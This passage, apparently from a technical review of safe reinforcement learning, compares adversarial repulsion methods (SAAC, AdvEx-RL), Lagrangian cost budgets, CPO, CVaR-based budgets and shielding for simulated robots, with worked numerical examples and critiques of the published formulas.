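- **SAAC-Cons** uses the constraint itself. The adversary gets a reward of 1 when the agent breaks the constraints and 0 otherwise. The paper specifies that all the constraints must be broken, which would ignore a robot that exceeded its joint speeds but not its joint angles.
- **SAAC-CVaR** uses the average of the worst quarter of predicted returns, with a minus sign, so the adversary seeks actions with very bad worst cases.
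- **SAAC-MSD** uses the mean and standard deviation of the return.

The printed formula for SAAC-MSD appears to have the wrong sign. It sets the adversary's value to the mean return minus one standard deviation. Suppose one action has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. The formula scores them at 9 and 2, so an adversary that maximises it prefers the safer action and pushes the agent towards the riskier one. With a minus sign in front, as in the CVaR formula, the scores would be −9 and −2, and the adversary would prefer the riskier action. Flet-Berliac and Basu probably intended this, but it is unclear from the paper which version they ran.

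A second difficulty is that the standard deviation is estimated from all the states and actions in a batch. If this gives one number for the whole batch, it shifts every action's score equally and does not change which actions the adversary favours. With the corrected sign, the adversary would then favour actions only for their low expected return. An agent trained away from those actions would behave like ordinary SAC at a lower temperature, α₀/(1 + β₀).

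SAAC-MSD and SAAC-CVaR derive risk from the reward alone, so they account for a broken constraint only if it affects the reward.

### Fewer failures, but thousands remain

Flet-Berliac and Basu tested SAAC on simulated walking robots, training each method for one million steps with nine random seeds. The two-legged walker and one four-legged robot had limits on their joint angles and speeds, while another four-legged robot had to keep its body upright. They compared SAAC with SAC and TQC, an algorithm related to SAC that predicts a range of possible returns. TQC-CVaR is a cautious version of TQC that ignores the highest 16% of those predictions.

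The table shows the average number of failures accumulated over training. Only SAAC-MSD, the best version on the walker, was tested on the four-legged tasks.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped, upright | Quadruped, joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 65.9 | 8,444 | 12,583 |
| TQC | not tested | 8,298 | 11,739 |
| TQC-CVaR | not tested | 6,298 | 9,016 |
| SAAC-Cons | 48.7 | not tested | not tested |
| SAAC-CVaR | 54.4 | not tested | not tested |
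| SAAC-MSD | 19.3 | 4,633 | 8,069 |

Compared with SAC, SAAC-MSD cut failures by 71% on the walker and by 45% and 36% on the two quadruped tasks. Compared with TQC-CVaR, the reductions were 26% and 10%, and the smaller reduction is about the size of the standard deviation between runs. Thousands of failures remained in both quadruped tasks, far too many for a real machine. The experiments did not include a Lagrangian method or a shield, so they do not show whether repulsion is better than the usual ways of enforcing a constraint.

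Some of the improvement may have come from faster learning. SAAC-MSD reached its maximum return 2.2 times as fast as SAC on the walker, leaving less time for clumsy early behaviour. Faster learning cannot be the whole explanation, because SAAC-CVaR learned twice as fast as SAC but had only 17% fewer failures. On the upright quadruped, SAAC-MSD learned only 1.2 times as fast as SAC but had 45% fewer failures.

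On the walker, SAAC-Cons reduced failures by 26%. SAAC-MSD reduced them much more, even though SAAC-Cons was the only version whose adversary learned from the constraint. These results support SAAC-MSD as an algorithm, but they are weak evidence that it works by steering the agent away from unsafe behaviour.

### AdvEx-RL: learning to fail first

In SAAC, a single policy has to be useful and also behave differently from the adversary. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) divides these two jobs between two policies. Its method, AdvEx-RL, has three stages.

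1. **Learn to be unsafe.** An adversary trains with SAC, using the cost of safety violations as its reward. The entropy bonus encourages it to try many ways of causing them.
2. **Learn to be different.** A safety policy learns to diverge from the adversary. It practises from states along routes generated by the adversary, by the task policy or by random actions, so it also learns how to escape from danger.
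3. **Intervene.** A separate task policy controls the robot. Before each action, the adversary's critic estimates the cost that could follow. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the safety policy chooses the action instead.

The safety policy does not depend on the task, so a designer can combine it with any task policy in the same environment. But the adversary has to act in that environment and cause as many violations as it can, which is acceptable only in a simulator. In SAAC, by contrast, the adversary learns from stored experience.

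The critic in the third stage estimates an action's cost assuming that the adversary chooses every later action. This estimate is cautious, because a competent task policy could often recover from the same position. The right threshold differs between environments, and Rahman and colleagues choose it by testing several values.

They found that divergence alone was not enough of a goal for the second stage, because the safety policy also has to bring the robot back to a safe state. They therefore added an estimate of future cost, Q_est, and the safety policy in effect maximises

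E[ln π_safe(a | s) − ln π_adv(a | s) − Q_est(s, a)].

The first two terms are the KL divergence between the policies. (The printed formula has a plus sign before ln π_adv, which would draw the safety policy towards the adversary and contradict the purpose of the method.)

### Does more divergence mean less risk?

Rahman and colleagues present a theorem that increasing a policy's KL divergence from the adversary reduces the probability of a violation. The theorem assumes that the adversary is optimal and has explored enough, and that every state has an action that can lead to a safe state. The last assumption does not hold for a robot that has already tipped too far to recover.

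Even under these assumptions, the claim is not true in general. Suppose the adversary takes an unsafe action 80% of the time and two safe actions 10% of the time each. A policy that takes each safe action half the time has no risk and a KL divergence of 1.61 from the adversary. A policy that takes one safe action 98% of the time and the unsafe one 2% of the time is less safe, but its divergence from the adversary is larger, at 2.16.

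The risky policy has the larger divergence because it concentrates on one action. Adding each policy's entropy to its divergence corrects for this and gives 2.30 for the safe policy and 2.26 for the risky one. SAAC's higher temperature makes exactly this correction when α and β keep their theoretical relationship. AdvEx-RL has no entropy bonus for its safety policy, so it depends more on the added cost estimate.

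The KL divergence also has no upper limit. The proof in the AdvEx-RL paper cites Pinsker's inequality as an upper bound, but the inequality gives only a lower bound on the divergence, based on the difference in probabilities. The safety policy can therefore keep increasing its score by making its actions ever less likely under the adversary, long after this stops reducing risk.

### AdvEx-RL under attack

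Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL in Safety Gym, a common set of safety benchmarks, and in three simulated navigation tasks (Maze, Navigation 1 and Navigation 2) where an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries. They compared it with seven other methods, including SAC without any safety measure, a fixed penalty in the reward, two methods with Lagrange multipliers, and a version of Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy near danger.

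The researchers replaced a growing share of each agent's actions with random ones or with actions chosen by an adversary, and averaged each result over 100 episodes. Without attacks, all the methods were safe. As the attacks became more frequent, most of the comparison methods got much worse, particularly when an adversary chose the actions. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75% according to the results section, although the abstract gives 75% as an average. It was also the most robust method in Navigation 1 when the researchers made the dynamics ten times as variable as in training.

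The safety score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first violation, averaged over episodes. With episodes of 100 steps, an agent that always crashes at step 75 scores 75%. So does an agent that crashes immediately in a quarter of its episodes and never in the others. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that three quarters of episodes were safe.

An agent could get a perfect safety score by standing still, so the researchers also multiplied the score by a measure of how close the agent came to its goal. AdvEx-RL stayed above 80% on this combined score. It is odd that this figure is higher than the safety score alone, since the multiplier exceeds 1 only if the agent finishes closer to the goal than the task requires.

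Switching between two policies can trap a robot in a loop, in which the safety policy moves it away from an obstacle and the task policy moves it back. Rahman and colleagues looked for such loops in 100,000 episodes and found none, though they checked only 20 steps ahead.

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) tested AdvEx-RL's safety policy again with a more selective attack. They recorded 500 episodes of an agent trained with SAC, identified the situations where its estimated risk was highest, and forced it to take adversarial actions there. In Navigation 2, an attack rate of 50% reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. They then protected the agent with different safety methods, without retraining its task policy. AdvEx-RL's safety policy worked better than Recovery RL and SQRL, which trains one policy for both the task and safety.

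The attacks in this second test came from the adversary that AdvEx-RL had used in training. As with the Go programs, success against them is therefore weak evidence that the trained policy would withstand new opponents.

It is also hard to tell how much of the protection comes from repulsion, because the method has a separate policy that can take over. So does Recovery RL, the second-best method in the 2023 tests. A system that can replace a bad action has an advantage over a single policy whose actions an attacker has changed. Isolating the effect of repulsion would require comparing this safety policy with one trained only to minimise cost, using the same shield for both.

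### When being different is safer

With an optimal adversary and the right amount of entropy, repelling the agent from the adversary is equivalent to penalising the adversary's estimate of risk. Actions the adversary is less likely to take are then always less risky, so moving away from it is a good guide to safety. However, SAAC and AdvEx-RL both use neural-network adversaries that only approximate the optimal policy.

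The bell curve in SAC is one source of error. Suppose a robot drives along a ridge with a drop on each side, with steering commands from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The ideal adversary would steer left or right and rarely go straight, but a bell curve has only one peak, so the adversary must favour one side. If its peak is at −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then, ignoring the squashing at the ends of the range, the agent's repulsion bonus is about 10.7β higher for steering to 0.8 than for going straight. This bonus pushes the agent off the other side of the ridge. The adversary's critic could still rate both drops as dangerous, so a penalty based directly on that critic would avoid the mistake.

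An adversary may also find a different failure from the one that threatens the agent. A walking robot might learn to lean too far forward because this increases its speed, while the adversary learns to fall by folding the knees, which is easier. The two policies are already far apart, so SAAC would reduce the weight on repulsion even though the agent keeps falling forward. The adversary's entropy bonus helps by spreading its policy over several kinds of failure, but only as widely as its bell-curve distribution of actions allows.

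*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) trains an agent on whole episodes that the algorithm has labelled as good or bad. The paper proves that a policy which never produces a violating episode satisfies the constraint, provided such a policy exists. But learning from bad episodes alone need not improve the return, because even a complete record of unsafe behaviour does not tell the agent what it should do.

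A small example from the paper shows why. An agent can follow four routes with returns of 3, 4, 5 and 3, which it initially takes with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Its average return is 3.5. The first route is unsafe. If the agent drops it and keeps the other three in their original proportions, its average return rises to 3.6. But an agent that only has to avoid the first route could instead take the fourth every time, for a return of 3.

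Hoang and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad actions without limit makes the training objective unbounded, so they restrict that term to a finite range. In two Safety Gym tasks, their method worked much better with both good and bad episodes than with either alone. In SAAC, the reward guides the agent towards desired behaviour. The safety policy in AdvEx-RL has no task reward and uses its cost estimate to choose among the many behaviours that differ from the adversary's.

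An agent can also use bad examples to learn a cost, instead of a policy to avoid. *OSIL* (2026) infers a cost from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, some of it marked as undesirable, and trains a critic to predict that cost. The new policy stays close to the recorded behaviour overall, while the critic steers it towards actions with lower predicted cost. The critic's weight depends on estimated cost rather than on distance from a bad policy, and it rises when the policy's actions have a higher average cost than the recorded ones.

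If the designer already has a safe policy, the agent can learn to move towards it instead of away from an adversary. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* penalises the main agent for differences between its action probabilities and those of a separate safe agent. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides* (2024), a very cautious emergency policy kept two kinds of guided agent safe throughout learning, and one of them outperformed the other methods at the task. SAAC and AdvEx-RL don't offer this protection during training, but they can start without a safe policy if the designer can tolerate the failures from which the adversary learns.

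## Keeping expected cost within a budget

A cost budget lets the designer set in advance how much failure to allow, whereas with SAAC the designer finds out only afterwards how many failures the settings allow. SAC-Lagrangian combines a budget with maximum-entropy RL by adding a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier λ to SAC. Ha and colleagues used it on their Minitaur with a limit on the cost at each step. Yang and colleagues, who trained their exploring guide with it, describe a version that limits the total discounted cost.

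### One update of SAC-Lagrangian

The replay buffer stores the cost c of each step alongside the reward. Each update then has five parts.

1. The reward critic learns as in ordinary SAC, with the entropy bonus in its target.
2. The cost critic learns from the target c + γQ_c(s′, a′). It has no entropy term, so Q_c estimates the discounted cost alone.
3. The actor reduces the loss E[α ln π(a | s) − Q(s, a) + λQ_c(s, a)].
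4. The temperature α moves to keep the policy near its entropy target, also as in ordinary SAC.
5. λ rises in proportion to E[Q_c(s, a)] − d, the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the budget, and falls when the estimate is below the budget. It never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot can move fast, with an action value of 10 and an expected cost of 3, or slowly, with a value of 8 and a cost of 1. At α = 0.5, the ideal policy moves fast 98% of the time when λ = 0, 50% when λ = 1 and 12% when λ = 1.5.

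Training pushes the actor toward actions with a low estimated cost, including some whose cost is underestimated. SAC guards against the equivalent error for reward, which is overestimation, by taking the lower of two estimates, but a single cost critic has no such protection.

The fifth step is also approximate, because the budget applies to a whole episode but the update averages Q_c over all stored states. If a robot passes its only hazard at the start of each episode, most stored states have almost no cost ahead of them, and λ will be too low.

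The designer also has to account for discounting when setting the budget. If 25 unsafe steps are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, they average 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, their discounted total is about 0.025/0.01 = 2.5, so a budget of 25 for the discounted cost would allow about 250 unsafe steps instead of 25.

### Why λ overshoots

λ reacts to the policy's cost, and the policy takes time to react to λ. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy trained for long enough at a fixed λ would have a cost of 65 − 20λ, which makes λ = 2 the right price. In each round, λ changes by 0.05 times the excess cost. The policy then moves halfway to the cost it would eventually have at the new λ.

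| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Cost | 65 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 25 |

λ reaches its correct value in the first round, but the policy still has a cost of 45, so λ climbs to 3. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ falls too far, and the cost goes over budget again before both settle.

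This method makes violations early in training unavoidable. λ has to rise from 0 to 2, and each unit of excess cost raises it by only 0.05, so the agent must accumulate a net excess of 40. Doubling the step size to 0.1 halves that excess, but λ would then overshoot to 4, and the cost would drop to 5 before rebounding to 32.5. PID versions of the method also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. They make λ oscillate less, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) note in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*.

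In simulations by Ha and colleagues, a robot trained with SAC-Lagrangian fell about 40 times while learning to walk. That was less than half as often as with plain SAC, but more often than with SAC using the best fixed penalty. In Yang and colleagues' hardest navigation task, where the hazards were in new places in every episode, SAC-Lagrangian never learned a safe policy.

### Constrained policy optimisation

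*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that aims to keep every policy close to the budget during training, not only the last one. At each update, CPO compares the current policy's cost with the budget and looks for the best nearby policy that should stay within it. It does this without a multiplier that builds up over time.

CPO uses the advantage A(s, a), which is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. A_C is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy π_k, CPO chooses the new policy π that maximises E[A(s, a)] subject to

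C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The states in these averages come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. If the current cost is 20, the budget is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05. If the current cost is 30, the average must be −0.05 or lower.

The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be useful. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates match the true return and cost in both value and slope at the current policy. They become less accurate as the new policy visits other states.

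Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an exact update can exceed the budget:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 1,400ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is empty unless ε_C is below about 0.07.

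They also derived an update that would keep every policy within the budget, provided the first one was. This update includes a safety margin that grows with the change in the policy. For discount factors close to 1, the margin is so large that each update could change the policy only slightly. CPO therefore drops the margin, which speeds up learning but creates some risk of exceeding the budget. CPO also solves its update only approximately, and it may need separate recovery steps when the cost goes over the budget.

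In tests by Yang and colleagues, CPO still exceeded its budget early in training, and it too failed to become safe in the hardest task.

### The Safety Gym comparison

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers shared tasks and a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main framework for safe exploration. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the paper compared PPO, the related trust-region method TRPO, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO.

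According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the simple Lagrangian methods did as well as the more sophisticated approaches or better. The result was unfavorable to CPO, even though CPO's lead author was one of the benchmark's three authors. It helps explain why researchers still use Lagrangian methods widely, despite their oscillation and weaker theory.

### What an average hides

SAC-Lagrangian and CPO constrain the average cost across episodes, but they don't limit the cost of any single episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed this problem in an agent trained to drive a simulated car past hazards to a goal. The agent had a budget on average cost, and its average was just below the limit. But its cost in individual episodes often exceeded the limit, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

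They therefore limit the expected excess, the average of max(cost − budget, 0). With a budget of 25, this is 0 for a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode, but 22.5 for one with a cost of 250 in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest. Episodes below the budget no longer offset those above it. Their agent, which builds on SAC, also tracks the cost so far, so it can become more careful when it has used most of its budget. In the car task, the expected excess fell almost to zero for a fairly small loss of return.

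The agent receives the budget as an input, so a designer can change the limit after training and see how much the return increases with each extra unit of cost allowed. The agent outperformed the comparison methods in all sixteen navigation tasks tested, and matched or outperformed them in all six tasks with a speed limit.

### Budgets for the worst cases

The budget can also limit the CVaR of the cost, which is the average of the upper part of its distribution, instead of the overall average. WCSAC (worst-case SAC) trains a cost critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs and adds λ times the CVaR to the actor's loss.

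Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, point out a weakness in how WCSAC adjusts λ. It relies on the critic's estimate of the risk, so if the critic underestimates rare costs early in training, λ stays too low. Their algorithm uses the costs of recent episodes instead:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR of recent episode costs − d)).

CVaR is never lower than the average, so λ rises faster after bad episodes than it would under an ordinary budget, and falls more slowly after good ones. The actor still depends on the critic to identify risky actions. "Langevin" refers to a separate change, in which the algorithm has three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to their training, making them less likely to all make the same errors.

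The researchers tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark that includes navigation tasks and walking robots with a speed limit. The budget was 25 in every task, and they trained each method five times. The table gives the average return and cost for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
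| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 935 / 18.6 | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 |
| Car, reach a goal | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| Point, reach a goal | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |

Safe Langevin SAC kept its average cost within the budget in all ten tasks, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in four and WCSAC in one. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest cost of the six methods in seven tasks, including a tie with WCSAC. In four tasks, it also had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the budget.

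These averages include some failures. On Hopper, the cost varied by ±23.4 between training runs, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget. The tests also used the mode of each policy, so they do not measure the cost of exploring. During training, λ stayed fixed for the first 100,000 steps. In a driving simulator with random traffic, none of the methods stayed within the budget of 0.1, although Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest cost.

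The "worst cases" in these experiments were the worst half of episodes, which is only mildly cautious. If a policy has no cost in at least half of its episodes, its CVaR at this level is twice its average cost. A CVaR limit of 25 is then the same as an ordinary budget of 12.5, which still allows a disaster with a cost of 1,000 in 1.25% of episodes.

Keswani and colleagues also tried using the worst 20% of cases, and found that smaller fractions reduced the cost during training while returns stayed competitive. But CVaR is harder to estimate for smaller fractions. Their bound on the estimation error scales as one over the square root of the fraction, so going from the worst 50% to the worst 1% makes it about seven times as large.

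### When the entropy target and the budget conflict

SAC-Lagrangian has to keep entropy above one limit and cost below another, and sometimes no policy can do both. Suppose a robot has one motor that takes commands from −1 to 1, any command outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1 is unsafe, and the budget allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. The usual entropy target for one motor is −1. A normal distribution with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so even when it is centred on zero, about 26% of its commands are unsafe, or 260 in 1,000 steps. Meeting the budget would require lowering the entropy to about −1.7.

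If every state were like this, the two multipliers would work against each other. λ would rise because the policy exceeded the cost budget, and the policy would become more precise. α would then rise because the policy was too predictable. As both multipliers grew, the reward would have less influence on the policy.

The entropy target is only an average, so in most tasks the agent can meet it while acting precisely near hazards and more randomly elsewhere. A higher α still weakens the effect of a given λ, because the odds of choosing a risky action depend on the ratio λ/α. An entropy target that is too high therefore makes λ rise further, and the agent incurs more excess cost while it rises.

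In Ha and colleagues' experiments, SAC's random exploration was jerky and wore down the motors, a problem their budget did not cover. To reduce the wear, they smoothed the commands with a filter that removed most variation faster than five cycles per second. Ha and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Keswani and colleagues all left out a test that varied the entropy target while holding the budget fixed, so their results do not show how much of the remaining cost comes from the entropy target.

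The conflict may also make finished policies look safer than the budget required. During training, λ responds to the cost of randomly sampled actions. If the designer then switches to the policy's mode, the random errors disappear but the caution that λ produced remains. This could partly explain why many of the costs in the table are far below 25.

### Budgets under attack

A cost budget covers only the conditions in which the agent trained. If the Lagrange multiplier λ is above zero at the solution, the best policy's expected cost equals the budget, which leaves no margin for changes such as a slippery floor or a worn joint. One remedy is to require the policy to stay within budget against an adversary, but the usual Lagrangian method can then fail.

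*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* explains that the worst disturbance for reward may not be the worst for cost. Suppose a delivery robot with a cost budget of 2 earns a return of 10 at no cost by crossing a bridge. A headwind would cut the return to 5 without adding cost. A crosswind would cut the return only to 9 but raise the cost to 4, which is over budget.

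The Lagrangian method normally trains one adversary to minimise return − λ × cost. This objective is 5 for the headwind and 9 − 4λ for the crosswind, so the adversary chooses the headwind whenever λ is below 1. The recorded cost is then zero, λ falls further, and the agent never learns that a crosswind would make it exceed the budget.

The paper's algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a fixed, heavy penalty that applies only above the budget:

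return − λ[cost − d]₊.

With λ = 30, the crosswind scores 9 − 60 = −51, so the adversary chooses it. If no disturbance can break the budget, the penalty is zero and the adversary minimizes the return instead. A single adversary can therefore search for both budget violations and low returns, but the designer has to choose λ by hand again, which a budget was supposed to avoid.

RHC-UCRL also learns a model of how the world responds to the agent and the adversary. The agent plans with the most favourable predictions that fit the data, and the adversary plans with the least favourable. Under certain conditions, the average violation per episode approaches zero as training continues, and cautious episodes cannot offset unsafe ones in this average. However, the bound on violations grows exponentially with episode length. It also measures violations when the agent faces the adversary that the algorithm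 has trained, which may not be the worst possible.

The experiments covered two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright. In both, RHC-UCRL stayed within its budget while an adversary disturbed the motion, but a similar algorithm without a budget exceeded the same limit. On the cart, the second algorithm went over the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed over it. The experiments did not include a Lagrangian method with a single adversary, so they do not show how often the problem with the two winds arises in practice.

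In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) studied teams of agents that had learned to cooperate under safety constraints. By falsifying what a few of the agents observed, an attacker could greatly increase the team's safety cost while its task reward stayed about the same. The same attack could plausibly work on any agent that gives up reward to stay within a budget, since exceeding the budget need not make it worse at its task. An operator who monitors only the reward could miss the attack, so the cost also needs monitoring after training.

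## Blocking unsafe actions with shields and learned safe sets

A budget changes which actions a policy tends to choose, but the agent still carries out whatever the policy picks. A shield checks each action first and blocks or replaces those that carry too much risk. If its risk estimates are accurate, it protects the agent throughout training, even before the agent has learned anything.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), early shields enforced rules written in formal logic. The shields' guarantees held as long as the rules and the model of the environment were accurate.

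Building and using a shield takes four steps.

1. The designer writes a model of the dynamics that matter for safety. For a robot near a staircase, the model needs the robot's position and its chance of slipping, but not the contents of the parcel it carries.
2. The designer states a safety rule, such as never falling down the stairs, and a risk threshold δ.
3. Before training, a program computes the risk of every action in every state. It permits the actions whose risk is at most δ.
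4. While the agent runs, the shield looks up the current state and blocks every other action.

The risk of an action is the probability that the agent will eventually break the rule if it takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose a path beside a cliff has three rows. Row 3 is dry ground, rows 2 and 1 are ice, and row 1 runs along the edge. The agent can move forward along the path, away from the cliff, or towards it. On ice, it has a 10% chance of sliding one row towards the cliff instead.

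Let p₁ and p₂ be the lowest achievable probabilities of falling from rows 1 and 2. The safest plan is to head for dry ground and stay there, so

p₁ = 0.1 + 0.9p₂,

p₂ = 0.1p₁.

The solution is p₁ = 0.110 and p₂ = 0.011. The risk of each action follows from these values.

| Position | Away from the cliff | Forward | Towards the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3, dry | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Row 2, ice | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.110 |
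| Row 1, ice at the edge | 0.110 | 0.199 | 1 |

At δ = 0.05, the agent may walk along row 2 but may not step from there to the edge. If it slides into row 1, no action meets the threshold, so the shield permits only the least risky one, moving away. At δ = 0.01, an agent that starts on dry ground can never step onto the ice.

The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole episode. Each figure in the table assumes that the agent plays safe from the next step onwards, but the agent can take another risk instead. At δ = 0.05, it can keep walking along row 2, where each forward step has a 1% chance of making it slide twice in a row and fall. Over 50 forward steps, the chance of a fall is about 40%. In this example, a threshold of zero would rule out falls for an agent that starts on dry ground.

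### A cliff and a patrol

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software toolkit that computes these risks and connects the shield to standard training programs. The toolkit includes a pre-shield, which gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and a post-shield, which replaces the agent's chosen action if it is too risky.

They tested pre-shields on two small grids, with five training runs per setting. In the first grid, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava to reach a goal. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling in. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent kept its distance from the lava, earned high rewards early and had only a few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

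In the second, an opponent patrolled the grid and the agent had to reach a goal without being caught. The shield's threshold was zero. The agent with the shield soon reached the goal reliably and avoided the opponent. The agent without the shield never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily.

The opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield accounted for any move it could make. The toolkit computes the risks as if the opponent were trying to capture the agent, so the guarantee would also cover an opponent that pursued the agent. However, the shield may have blocked some moves that were harmless against this patrol.

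The comparison is weak evidence of how well the agents learn to avoid danger, because the shield started with an exact model of the grid and the other agent had to learn the same facts by failing. The toolkit also has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small problems.

### Shields without an exact model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the exact model with a Gaussian process learned from experience. This is a statistical model that predicts a value along with a margin of uncertainty, which narrows where there is more data. The designer also supplies a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the robot never leaves while this controller is running.

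Before each action, the shield predicts the result of taking that action and then running the backup controller for N steps. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately. The check assumes nothing about the learned policy, which can be any neural network.

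Adding up the risk allowed at each step gives an upper limit on the risk for the whole episode. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the total risk is at most 0.1, so the episode has at least a 90% chance of being safe. The proof requires a valid invariant set, a learned model whose errors stay within its stated uncertainty, and predictions that are approximately Gaussian. Early in training, the model's errors did not yet stay within its stated uncertainty, and the agent broke the safety rules.

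By the end of training, the agent was safe in every test on all ten tasks. The table gives the return and the probability of safety for four of these tasks, averaged over five runs. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a multiplier on cost.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, target speed | 30.7 / 100% | 152.0 / 98% | 171.0 / 81% |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 / 100% | −30.4 / 99.5% | 73.2 / 88% |
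| Second obstacle course | 22.9 / 100% | 15.3 / 94% | 34.2 / 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 / 100% | 1,005 / 98% | 624 / 0% |

The shield had a large advantage because the other two methods had no backup controller. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing, and the return of 1,000 came from the backup controller keeping the robot upright. A good shield of this type therefore needs a backup controller that can stabilise the robot over a wide region, which is hard to find for complex machines.

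*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, an algorithm that needs no model of the dynamics. It learns a backup critic that estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. The agent also tracks a budget for future cost. If its planned mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to stay within it. For example, if the plan has an expected cost of 4, the safest action has a cost of 1 and the remaining budget is 2, the shield uses the safest action two thirds of the time (ignoring discounting).

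Because ProSh works on probabilities, it can permit a risky action some of the time. The robot with two gaits got the best return within its budget when it chose between them by tossing a coin. A shield with a fixed threshold could only always allow the fast gait or always block it.

The expected cost under ProSh is at most

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the backup critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the limit, which would double a budget of 10. Nobody can measure the largest error of a neural network over all states and actions, so the theorem tells a designer how accurate the critic must be without showing that a trained critic is that accurate.

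Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with three runs each. The average cost stayed below the budget throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In the two hardest tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, ProSh was much safer than the Lagrangian methods and CPO, but its costs did not reliably stay under the budget. Only one method was safer in those two tasks, and it earned almost no reward. The guarantee and these results concern average cost, so they do not rule out individual episodes with a high cost.

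Ascari and colleagues train an agent to stay safe over the long term using a rule that covers only one step ahead. The agent chooses between ready-made behaviours, such as driving to the next intersection. A safety critic learns the probability that the whole behaviour will finish without breaking the rule. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each behaviour by that safety probability and rescales the results to add up to one.

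The method was tested in a simulated city where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours and the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the chosen one. Compared with a one-step shield, the method reduced violations by 75% with a critic learned during training and by 98% with a critic trained beforehand. These tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors.

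### A maximum-entropy agent behind a shield

In an earlier example, a maximum-entropy agent chose between an action worth 10 and a mistake worth 0. At α = 5, it made the mistake on 11.9% of its visits. If a shield blocks the mistake, its probability is zero at every temperature. The permitted actions keep their relative odds:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s), with the sum over permitted actions b.

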